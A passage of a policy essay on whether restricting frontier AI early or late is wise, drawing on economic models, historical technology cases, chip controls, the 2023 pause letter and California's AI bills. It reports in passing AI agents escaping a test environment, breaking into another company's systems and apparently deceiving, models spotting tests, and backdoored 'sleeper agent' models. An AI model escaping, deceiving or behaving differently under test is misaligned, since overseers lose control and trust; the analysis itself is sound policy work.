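This is the best theoretical case against early restriction, but it assumes that harm becomes visible. Decades of ordinary use of leaded petrol revealed very little about its harm. Learning by doing also works badly when the first clear sign of danger is the disaster itself. The argument is stronger for the familiar harms that Gans mainly considers, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks.

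Gans notes that laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way in use as in testing, as many physical goods do. They reveal less about a social media algorithm, whose effects depend on how millions of people respond to it.

### If people learn in both ways

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a single firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator about the danger, but it is willing to take more risk than society would like because it bears too little of the harm or keeps too much of the gain.

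Under what Koh and Sanguanmoo call an adaptive speed limit, the regulator sets a maximum scale for each period and adjusts later limits as evidence comes in. They prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result across everything the firm might know and however bold it might be. If the technology can be scaled only in a fixed number of steps, the adaptive speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

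The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it ran the technology itself. A bold firm will usually want to go at least that far. If the firm stops short, it probably has private information that going further is dangerous, or expects to learn something soon. Society benefits from that caution, since it has more to lose than the firm.

The argument fails if the firm is more cautious than society, perhaps because it fears lawsuits. Such a firm might hold back a useful product even below the limit. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the limit. The model gives no figure for the limit, which depends on probabilities and costs that people disagree about.

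Koh and Sanguanmoo do not treat their result as an argument for stopping AI early. They say that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the largest models now seems premature, because more powerful models have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. That judgement relies partly on hindsight, since nobody in 2023 knew how the next models would behave.

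### How much risk is growth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers the most extreme harm, human extinction. In its illustrative example, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction.

A year of life in the United States is worth about six times the average person's annual consumption, judging by what people pay to avoid small risks of death. In the model, society should keep using AI until that ratio reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

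| γ | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the growth rate divided by the risk is 5. That is below 6, so society should stop at once whatever the value of γ.

A second version of the model treats AI as a single gamble, with all the risk at the start. If γ is 2, the gamble is worth taking only when the risk of extinction is below 4.9 per cent. The break-even formula applies again, with E as the growth people would miss by forgoing AI and L as everything they would have had without it. The cutoff implies that L is about 19 times E. Even if AI made consumption infinite, the cutoff would rise only to 7.1 per cent.

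Longer lives make much more difference. If AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the cutoff would rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Jones explains that people can weigh a longer life directly against a risk of death, whereas extra consumption soon loses its value.

But this result comes from comparing AI now with no AI at all. If a few years of safety research could reduce the risk and the medical advances would still arrive afterwards, most people would prefer to wait, though some who are old or ill now would not. Jones says that the model leaves out safety research and delay. An online extension by Houlden, also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds the option of pausing. After Houlden fixed a programming error in August 2025, pausing was the best choice in some cases.

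The model also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because it also ends the future, and they would accept less risk than the model allows.

### When rivals keep going

A company that pauses alone loses business and may not make anyone much safer, because its competitors carry on. Two papers from late 2026 model this problem.

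In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) imagine two firms that can each race, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If both firms start level with safety research, they do better to keep pace with it than to race when the yearly risk from racing exceeds the extra profit growth. Suppose racing together raises each firm's profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research moves at half the racing speed. Keeping pace would raise profits by 5 per cent a year, 5 percentage points less than racing, so the firms should prefer to keep pace if the risk from racing is more than 5 per cent a year.

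Each firm might still be tempted to cheat. When the risk is low, the firms always race. When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. When it is high, racing is no longer stable, because each firm would rather stop than add to the danger. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, while secrecy makes it harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

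In this model, selfish firms might restrain themselves without a government, but only to avoid a disaster that would ruin them. Most of the harm from leaded petrol fell on other people's children, so the risk of it gave the Ethyl Corporation no reason to slow down.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three AI companies numerically. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe if the companies go at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

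| Case | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows sharply; its rivals respond | Differs by company | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

If one company slows down alone, it reduces risk only about a quarter as much as the same slowdown would if it bound all three companies. The reason is mostly commercial. Under a common rule, the companies would accept another month of delay if it cut the total hazard by 0.25 per cent. A company racing the others would demand a cut of 8.3 per cent. Fear of losing the market accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that, and another half a point arises because each company counts only its own third of the hazard.

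These figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan assumed how fast the companies race, then set the strength of competition to produce that speed. The common rule with no limit on delay would leave only 0.06 per cent of the companies' computing power for making AI more capable, which is closer to a halt than a slowdown. With a starting risk of 25 per cent instead of 75, competition accounts for less of the difference, though a common rule still reduces the risk to about 4 per cent.

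Delay can also make matters worse, because AI systems already in use may pose some danger every month, and a slower race exposes people to it for longer. In Gan's model, slowing down helps only because safety research progresses in the meantime. Without that progress, even a common rule would not slow the companies down.

Companies can also learn faster without slowing AI development. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. This cuts the risk from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any new capability. Slowing capability research as well reduces the risk by less than one more percentage point when the plan can delay progress by at most a year and customers can lose only a limited amount of service.

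### What changes the answer

Whether to act early depends mostly on five factors: the size of the harm, how easily people can reverse it, how they learn about it, how much is lost by waiting, and whether rivals also stop. To show roughly how much each factor matters, the table changes one at a time in the earlier example of a two-year pause. It shows how likely danger must be before a pause is better than immediate release.

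| Change to the example | Pause is better above |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Size of harm: $5 trillion instead of $500 billion | 0.4% |
| Reversibility: two years of use reveal the harm, and withdrawal stops it | 20% |
| Learning: tests detect only half of real dangers | 9.5% |
| Cost of waiting: the pause lasts four years | 9.1% |
| Rivals: they carry on and cause half the damage anyway | 11.8% |

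The problems also compound. A four-year pause is never the best choice if the tests detect only half of real dangers and rivals cause half the damage anyway. Immediate release is then better when the probability of danger is below 40 per cent, and a ban is better when it is higher.

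## Which of these cases does frontier AI resemble?

Frontier AI doesn't closely match any of the four earlier technologies, partly because companies release it in two different ways. An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which a company sets by training the model on huge amounts of data with thousands of specialised chips. Some companies keep the weights on their own computers and answer customers' requests from there, so they can change the model or switch it off. Others publish the weights, and anyone with suitable computers can then copy, alter and run the model.

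*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem of timing the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA | Encryption | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How soon harm shows | No accident ever appeared | Often hidden, because lost intelligence is secret | Decades | About a decade after the first warning | Quickly for some cyberattacks; unknown for the worst risks |
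| Can people reverse it? | Not if a dangerous germ had spread | Not once code is public | Exposure stops, but lost IQ does not return | Yes, over many decades | Yes for models on company computers; no for published weights |
| Safer substitutes | Weakened bacteria, synthetic genes | None as secure | Alcohol, better refining | Early for sprays, later for cooling | Partial: older, narrower or closely monitored models |
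| Producers | A few laboratories, then thousands | Anyone who can program | A few additive makers | A couple of dozen companies | A few at the frontier; more close behind |
| Ease of copying | Easy for trained biologists | Very easy | Needs a chemical plant | Needs a chemical plant | Very easy for published weights; training a new model is costly |
| Speed of change | Fast | Fast | Slow | Slow | Very fast |
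| Benefits lost by restricting it | Mostly short research delays | Sales and security | Small | Small for sprays, larger for cooling | Possibly very large |

Frontier models that stay on their makers' computers resemble CFCs in some ways, since a few companies make them in large facilities that officials could monitor. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the model is much more like encryption.

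### RAND's comparison

In a study for RAND, an American research organisation, Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in the same ways.

| Technology | Dangerous to safety or security? | Dual use? | Costly to enter the field? | Equipment or materials that governments can control? |
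|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Vermeer did not give AI its own column, because its risks and costs could develop in several ways. If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that governments can track, he thinks the nuclear model may be useful. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most decisions to the private sector, as they did with the Internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap to build, he prefers the approach scientists took to genetic engineering, and warns that heavy controls could fail as they did with encryption.

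A single capability could pass through more than one of these stages. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the best models with published weights were less than a year behind the best closed ones. A dangerous capability might therefore first require a few expensive data centres and be available to download a year later. Controls on chips would help most in the first stage.

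Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Governments concentrated on things they could find and count, such as fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Keeping the knowledge secret worked less well, and the American monopoly ended in 1949.

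Vermeer also found that controls work best when the people involved agree on the danger. The scientists at Asilomar were a small group with a narrow technical problem. When biologists called for a moratorium on editing inheritable human DNA, the ethical questions were harder and far more people had a stake. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genes, and other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. Vermeer therefore expects a moratorium on AI research to fail unless people agree on the risks. Many people who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause ignored it themselves.

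He treats genetic engineering as having no dual use. He limits this claim to policy at the time of Asilomar, but the methods could clearly help someone make a weapon. He also counts Asilomar as a success because scientists observed the pause and then agreed on rules for resuming work. That reflects well on how they organised the pause, but it doesn't show that the restrictions were necessary.

### Would people notice the harm in time?

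In a 2026 Cato Institute podcast, John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argued for waiting to regulate AI. He said that early aeroplanes were dangerous, but Orville Wright didn't need a regulator to tell him how to set the flaps. People found and fixed problems as they flew. Cochrane expects the same of AI, and wants anyone who proposes a rule to show first that the market has failed and that the rule would help.

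Cochrane was writing mainly about jobs, in response to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), whose signatories include sixteen Nobel laureates. It warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Cochrane replied that earlier machines created more jobs than they destroyed, and that AI had so far barely affected American employment or productivity statistics. In Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, the economist Noah Smith adds that businesses failed to predict how the last round of AI would affect workers, so they can hardly steer the next one.

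Waiting to restrict AI is a reasonable policy where the concern is job losses. Large losses would show up in official statistics, and governments could then respond with benefits or training. Some people would suffer in the meantime, but the harm would be at least partly reversible.

With other harms, the AI company may be the only one that knows what its model did, whereas plane crashes happen in public and leave wreckage to study. Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* discusses an incident in which hundreds of AI agents, which act on their own, left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems. The agents also took steps that looked like deliberate deception. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents could go unreported even under European law.

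Tests before release may miss dangers too. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability. Animal tests of leaded petrol in the 1920s falsely reassured the public, though their flaws were different.

Outsiders also depend on what companies let them publish. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was still freer than the US Bureau of Mines, whose results on leaded petrol needed the Ethyl Corporation's approval. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, but readers can't check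 much of METR's reasoning.

### Can anyone take a model back?

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible step in AI. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that published weights "come with no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily and that the risks spread across borders. CFCs break down over decades, but people can keep copying weights for as long as they want them.

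The danger from a particular model may still shrink, because programmers can fix the security holes it can find, and newer models can help them. *Beyond the Binary* also notes that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but cautions against treating this as proof of safety. The absence of such misuse is reasonable evidence about the models released so far, but much weaker evidence about more capable ones.

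Publishing weights also has benefits that a company's own service can't fully replace. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records elsewhere, and researchers can examine how it works. The case for restricting publication early is therefore strongest for models that testing suggests could cause severe harm.

Restrictions can be hard to reverse as well. Cochrane suspects that AI companies, having spent hundreds of billions of dollars on models and data centres, would welcome rules that keep out competitors. He also fears that a regulator who had to approve chatbots before release would use the power to censor them. American courts had begun to treat encryption code as speech by the late 1990s, so an approval requirement would probably be challenged in court quickly on these grounds. The censorship objection applies much less to a rule about, say, protecting model weights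 from theft.

### Rivals, copies and substitutes

Cochrane thinks the United States could slow its own AI companies but not China's. The encryption controls support part of his argument, since foreigners could copy American programs or write their own. The CFC treaty supports the opposite view, because its trade rules and payments to developing countries eventually brought in every large producer.

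*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that the fast spread of AI is a reason to keep safeguards. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, so a country that drops its safety rules to get ahead gains only a brief lead. Abiri, a law professor in China, adds that each country then faces rivals with the same dangerous capabilities and no safeguards.

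That is a good answer to people who want to abolish safety rules to win a race, but it is less useful as an argument that one country can make the world safer by slowing down. If rivals are only months behind, they may soon build whatever the cautious country has postponed. Judging by the same figures, a country that paused briefly would probably lose little of its lead, but it would also give the world little extra time unless the others paused too.

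Frontier AI is easier to control than encryption was because it depends on specialized chips, while a programmer in the 1990s could write a strong cipher on an ordinary computer. But Vermeer warns that controls on equipment could fail if people become able to build dangerous models on general-purpose computers.

Whether substitutes are available depends on what a government restricts. Refiners could replace the lead in gasoline with something that did the same job, while nothing else does everything a frontier model can. But if a rule only stopped companies from publishing the weights of the most capable models, most customers could still use those models through the companies' own services. If it delayed the next model, they could keep using the current one. The American ban on CFC sprays similarly covered only the use that was easiest to replace.

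### A technology that changes within months

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026, with the later figure measured on a new set of harder tasks. Time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, double about every 3.6 months.

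At that rate, an AI model's time horizon would grow tenfold in a year, and more than 300-fold in the roughly two and a half years the NIH took to loosen its first rules on recombinant DNA. It is far from certain that the trend will continue that long.

Because frontier AI is changing quickly, supporters of early limits conclude that governments can't wait for studies that take years. But the same rapid change could soon make a rule written for this year's models as outdated as the 40-bit limit on encryption keys. Leaded petrol and CFCs offer little guidance here. A gram of lead was as poisonous in 1970 as in 1925, so research on its effects stayed relevant for decades.

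METR's tests also show much slower progress on some kinds of work. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies can train a model on thousands of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but they have no such check for whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

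The largest disagreement about speed concerns AI that does AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz fears that AI could largely take over its own improvement within a year, probably with disastrous results.

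Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws the more limited conclusion that runaway progress is more likely than before but "far from inevitable". The faster progress counts against economists who expected a shortage of computing power to hold AI research back early on, but such a shortage could still appear later.

### What would a delay cost?

Lead and CFCs were useful, but other products could replace them for most uses. The possible benefits of AI are much larger. Cochrane compares AI to the steam engine, and cites nuclear power and genetically modified food as technologies that vague fears held back for a generation. The record on both is mixed, but the German reactor closures and the delay to Golden Rice show that excessive caution can kill or blind people.

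A rough calculation shows how much delaying AI could cost. Cochrane notes that even the greatest inventions have not raised American growth to 10 or 15 per cent a year, and his interviewer suggested that economists would consider an extra half a percentage point a big effect. If AI adds that much and a restriction postpones the whole gain by a year, output will be about 0.5 per cent lower in every later year than it would have been without the delay. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, about the size of America's, that is $150 billion a year. Replacing lead in American petrol for ten years would have cost less than half of one year's loss in total.

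The actual loss from slowing frontier AI would probably be smaller, because people could keep using existing models, which many businesses have barely begun to adopt. But if more capable models would lead to cures for diseases that current ones can't help with, the loss would include lives.

Medicine also shows why extra capability may not bring benefits at once. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) discusses the claim that superintelligent AI will soon cure nearly all diseases. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so the paper calls for researchers and regulators to find faster ways of testing drugs, such as computer simulations. If trials are the main obstacle, a one-year pause in building larger models would delay new medicines by less than a year, and faster trials might help patients more than a faster AI race would.

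### The speed of institutions

This reflects Kapoor and colleagues' broader view of AI. They expect it to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the Internet, which they call "normal" technologies despite their enormous impact.

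They criticise both AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and opponents who want to protect existing institutions from change. They say that slowing AI can provide valuable time, but that preserving the status quo for its own sake can do harm, for example when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

They also think governments and companies neglect resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they don't want to rely only on making models behave well or keeping them from people who would misuse them. Organisations could, for instance, repair old software and keep backups that an attacker can't reach.

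Resilience would have done little against lead, because children could not avoid breathing city air. It works much better against AI-assisted cyberattacks, and it still helps after someone has published a model's weights. But attackers can adopt a new tool without the training, contracts and approvals that a hospital needs. If institutions change slowly, they will also be slow to build resilience, which would make the extra time from a slowdown more valuable.

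### The demand for proof

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from gathering the evidence they need. It describes a "deny and delay" strategy that industries used in debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies paid for favourable research, emphasised doubts and asked for further study before anyone acted. Leaded petrol is not among the paper's examples, but it fits the pattern well because the industry paid for nearly all the research for 40 years.

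They see signs of the same strategy in AI. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. The article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* called for strong evidence before governments commit to strict rules, but it did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI businesses.

These are good reasons to examine who is asking for proof, but they don't show that AI is dangerous. A company would ask for more evidence whether or not the danger was real, and the saccharin makers who did so were right. AI also differs from lead in that many of its developers have warned about the risks themselves, as the biologists did in 1974. Cochrane's cynical explanation is that talk of immense power attracts investors and strict rules keep out competitors. But DuPont's support for limits on CFCs shows that a company can profit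 from a rule that is also justified.

Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with "process" regulation, such as making companies register large models, assess their risks and report incidents. They accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. Cochrane's fears about censorship and barriers to competition are much stronger objections to licences than to incident reports. Even so, paperwork costs small companies relatively more, and governments might later use the information to support stricter rules.

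### Disagreements about facts and about values

Many of these disputes are about facts, and better evidence could bring Cochrane and Casper closer together on them. Researchers can measure how quickly open models catch up, how well tests predict a model's behavior in use, and how much of AI research AI can do. Whether China would slow down if the United States did is also a factual question, though nobody can answer it without serious negotiations.

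It would not settle how much danger people should accept in return for faster growth or earlier cures. Two people who both put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent might still disagree about a pause because one is dying of cancer and the other has young children, or because they differ on how much the welfare of future generations matters.

The Stanford speakers asked who determines how much risk is acceptable, which is another question of values. Cochrane asks whether people should decide what benefits society by spending their own money or have a government agency decide for them. Many of the people who would bear the risk of a catastrophe never use frontier AI, so leaving the choice to customers would give them no say. A government can represent them, but only those within its borders.

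Arguments about the burden of proof mix the two kinds of disagreement. An official who wants to be 95 per cent sure of harm before acting is judging a needless restriction to be far worse than a missed danger, though the standard may seem neutral and scientific. That judgment might be reasonable for a decision about food labels, but it would be hard to defend when millions of lives are at risk.

### If the worst case is unrecoverable

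Lead harmed children for decades, but people survived to ban it and measure the damage. People necessarily survived every other case in this comparison too, because no historian could study a technology that had killed everyone. Since the record includes only dangers that people survived, it can make new ones look more manageable than they are.

Surviving four technologies would be weak evidence in any case. If each had carried a one-in-five chance of destroying civilisation, civilisation would still have survived all four about 41 per cent of the time. Casper and colleagues make a similar point with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. Those successes helped persuade engineers that they could neglect safety warnings.

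The possibility of such a disaster matters most for Cochrane's comparison with aviation. Aircraft became safer because each crash killed a limited number of people and taught engineers how to improve the next design. That method fails if the first serious accident is too destructive to recover from. Vermeer suggests that a major incident might create the agreement that AI governance now lacks, much as Hiroshima and Nagasaki shaped attitudes to nuclear weapons, but nobody can count on a smaller disaster coming first.

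Sceptics can reply that people can imagine almost any technology ending in catastrophe. Some biologists in the 1970s feared that gene splicing would start an epidemic, and a rule against research whenever someone could imagine a disaster would have stopped work that later produced insulin and many other medicines. Vermeer notes that accounts of AI catastrophes are much less detailed than those of nuclear war, which makes them harder to use in policy.

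A very large possible loss lowers the probability at which restriction makes sense, but not to zero. If the catastrophe would do 1,000 times as much harm as a needless restriction, the break-even probability is about 0.1 per cent. We can't tell from the historical cases whether the risk from AI is above or below that. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of such risks are not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate them. The lack of data is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't make the risk small, and a government that decides to do nothing is also relying on a guess about the risk.

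The older cases can still teach us how companies respond to warnings, how rules go out of date and how people discover hidden dangers. Years of refining ozone models did not reveal the reactions behind the Antarctic ozone hole, whereas Rowe and Martin learned a great deal about gene splicing by deliberately testing a bad case on mice. AI researchers run similar tests of worst-case behaviour, but an AI model, unlike a mouse virus, might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

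## Has AI itself been restricted too early or too late so far?

The short history of AI restrictions began in February 2019, when OpenAI, the company that later made ChatGPT, decided not to publish its newest language model. Some limits since then came before the models posed much danger, while others stalled in legislatures as models became capable of breaking into companies' computer systems.

### GPT-2's staged release

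The 2019 model, GPT-2, could continue a piece of writing for several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and produce spam in bulk. It first published a small version with 124 million weights and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

The restriction was easy to get around. In August 2019 two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. When OpenAI released the original, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

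The danger from GPT-2 therefore proved small, and the restriction was premature. It did little harm, mainly making some researchers wait nine months. Less obviously, it damaged OpenAI's credibility. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity, and people still bring up GPT-2 when a developer calls a model too dangerous to release. Anthropic said this about its Mythos model in April 2026, with better evidence, because testers could check how well the model found security holes.

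### The pause that nobody took

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then about a week old. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, who founded a rival AI company the same year. No major developer paused, so judging the letter requires estimating what a pause would have done.

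In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for slowing AI down now but writes that a pause in 2023 "made little sense". He judges a pause by what people would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about those dangers, he says, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

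Koh and Sanguanmoo also judged the letter premature. They finished their paper in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into another company. The break-in does not undermine what they say about 2023, because it came three years later and did little measured damage.

Amodei had a stake in the question, because Anthropic released its first commercial model in the same month as the letter and a pause would have held the company back. The comparison with bacteria also goes too far. In January 2024 *Sleeper Agents*, a paper by Anthropic and outside researchers, described models trained to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security holes when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. The researchers had to train the models to deceive, but they still learned something about deception from models of that generation.

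The letter also addressed Amodei's question by proposing that developers use the six months to agree on safety rules that independent experts would audit, and to help governments set up new regulators. Its defenders can reply to Amodei that institutions take years to build, so governments have to start before the danger arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo accept that going slowly can buy time for new laws and safety research, but their main model leaves this out and covers only learning. Their verdict on the letter therefore gives little weight to one of the best arguments for it.

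Amodei accepts much of this in another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. He worries that the steps governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology.

But building a regulator takes much longer than six months, and governments did not need a pause to begin. Britain founded a state institute to test AI models in November 2023, eight months after the letter, while companies kept training them. A pause might also have delayed AI by less than six months, because developers would have kept buying chips and improving their methods and could then have caught up. A full six-month delay would have moved the break-in of July 2026 to January 2027, probably still before Congress had voted on a major AI law.

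The cost of a pause is harder to judge. If postponing all the gains from AI by a year costs an economy the size of America's about $150 billion a year, postponing them by six months would cost half that. A six-month pause in 2023 would have cost much less, because GPT-4 would have stayed on sale and few businesses had started to use it.

A pause in 2023 would probably have been premature because it would have added little safety, even though the danger has not proved small. The letter's call for auditors and regulators was not premature, and most governments could have started work on both that year but did not.

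### California's two attempts

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it chose which models to cover by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law from the same senator, Scott Wiener.

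| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Safety plan | Write one and follow it | Publish one and follow it |
| Power to stop a release | Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None |
| Emergency shutdown | Required | Not required |
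| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

OpenAI and other opponents of SB 1047 warned that it would slow innovation and drive companies out of California. The bill was vetoed, so their predictions can't be tested.

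Amodei gives a different reason for caution. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, people could foresee that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, but not exactly how such risks would appear or how to test for them. Laws written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He therefore favoured transparency first, so that legislators could later use the evidence to write precise rules. In August 2024, however, Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, though the company was not certain. Anthropic later supported SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. Amodei now wants binding tests and a government power to block the release of dangerous models.

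The break-in of July 2026 partly tests the worry about drafting laws too early. SB 1047 would have required reports when a model acted without a user's request in a way that clearly raised the risk of critical harm, which describes the incident fairly well. Most of SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident depends on death, injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in that hurt nobody might count only under a clause about models that deceive their developers. In this respect the earlier bill fit the incident better, although legislators had less evidence when they wrote it.

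The bill might not have prevented the break-in. An auditor who visited once a year could easily have missed a problem that developed within weeks, and the damage was far below the bill's threshold for critical harm, which for a cyberattack was mass casualties or $500 million.

### Europe's early law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, mainly to control particular uses of AI such as facial recognition. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later. Legislators then added duties for the makers of general-purpose models and adopted the law in 2024.

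The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them, some until December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Some key rules have since been delayed, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post summarising New York Times reporting.

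Parekh adds that the Act's scientific panel on frontier models was appointed only in June 2026, more than five years after the proposal, and that the Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model is released in Europe. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the incident.

The Act was therefore early for some uses of AI and late for the most capable models. Its first drafters were in much the same position as the 1906 commissioners who worried about dust from motor cars. Companies spent money preparing for duties that later changed, but there is no reliable estimate of how much. Critics also blame the Act for Europe's weakness in AI, which is hard to test because Europe was already well behind the United States in AI investment before the Commission proposed the law.

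### Four years of chip controls

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the US government barred companies from selling the most powerful AI chips to China. The controls are useful evidence of how far a government can slow AI by restricting equipment. They are weak evidence about whether AI models are dangerous, because the government's aim was to limit China's military use of AI.

Chinese developers got around the chip restrictions by smuggling chips, renting chips in other countries over the internet, and training their models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. If each chip, with its cooling and networking, needs between one and two kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips.

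In a later instalment of the same newsletter, Parekh puts the American lead at three to six months. Critics can argue that such a small gap after four years of controls shows the policy failed, though nobody knows what the gap would have been without it. Chinese developers have complained for years about the shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the chip ban and had never been money.

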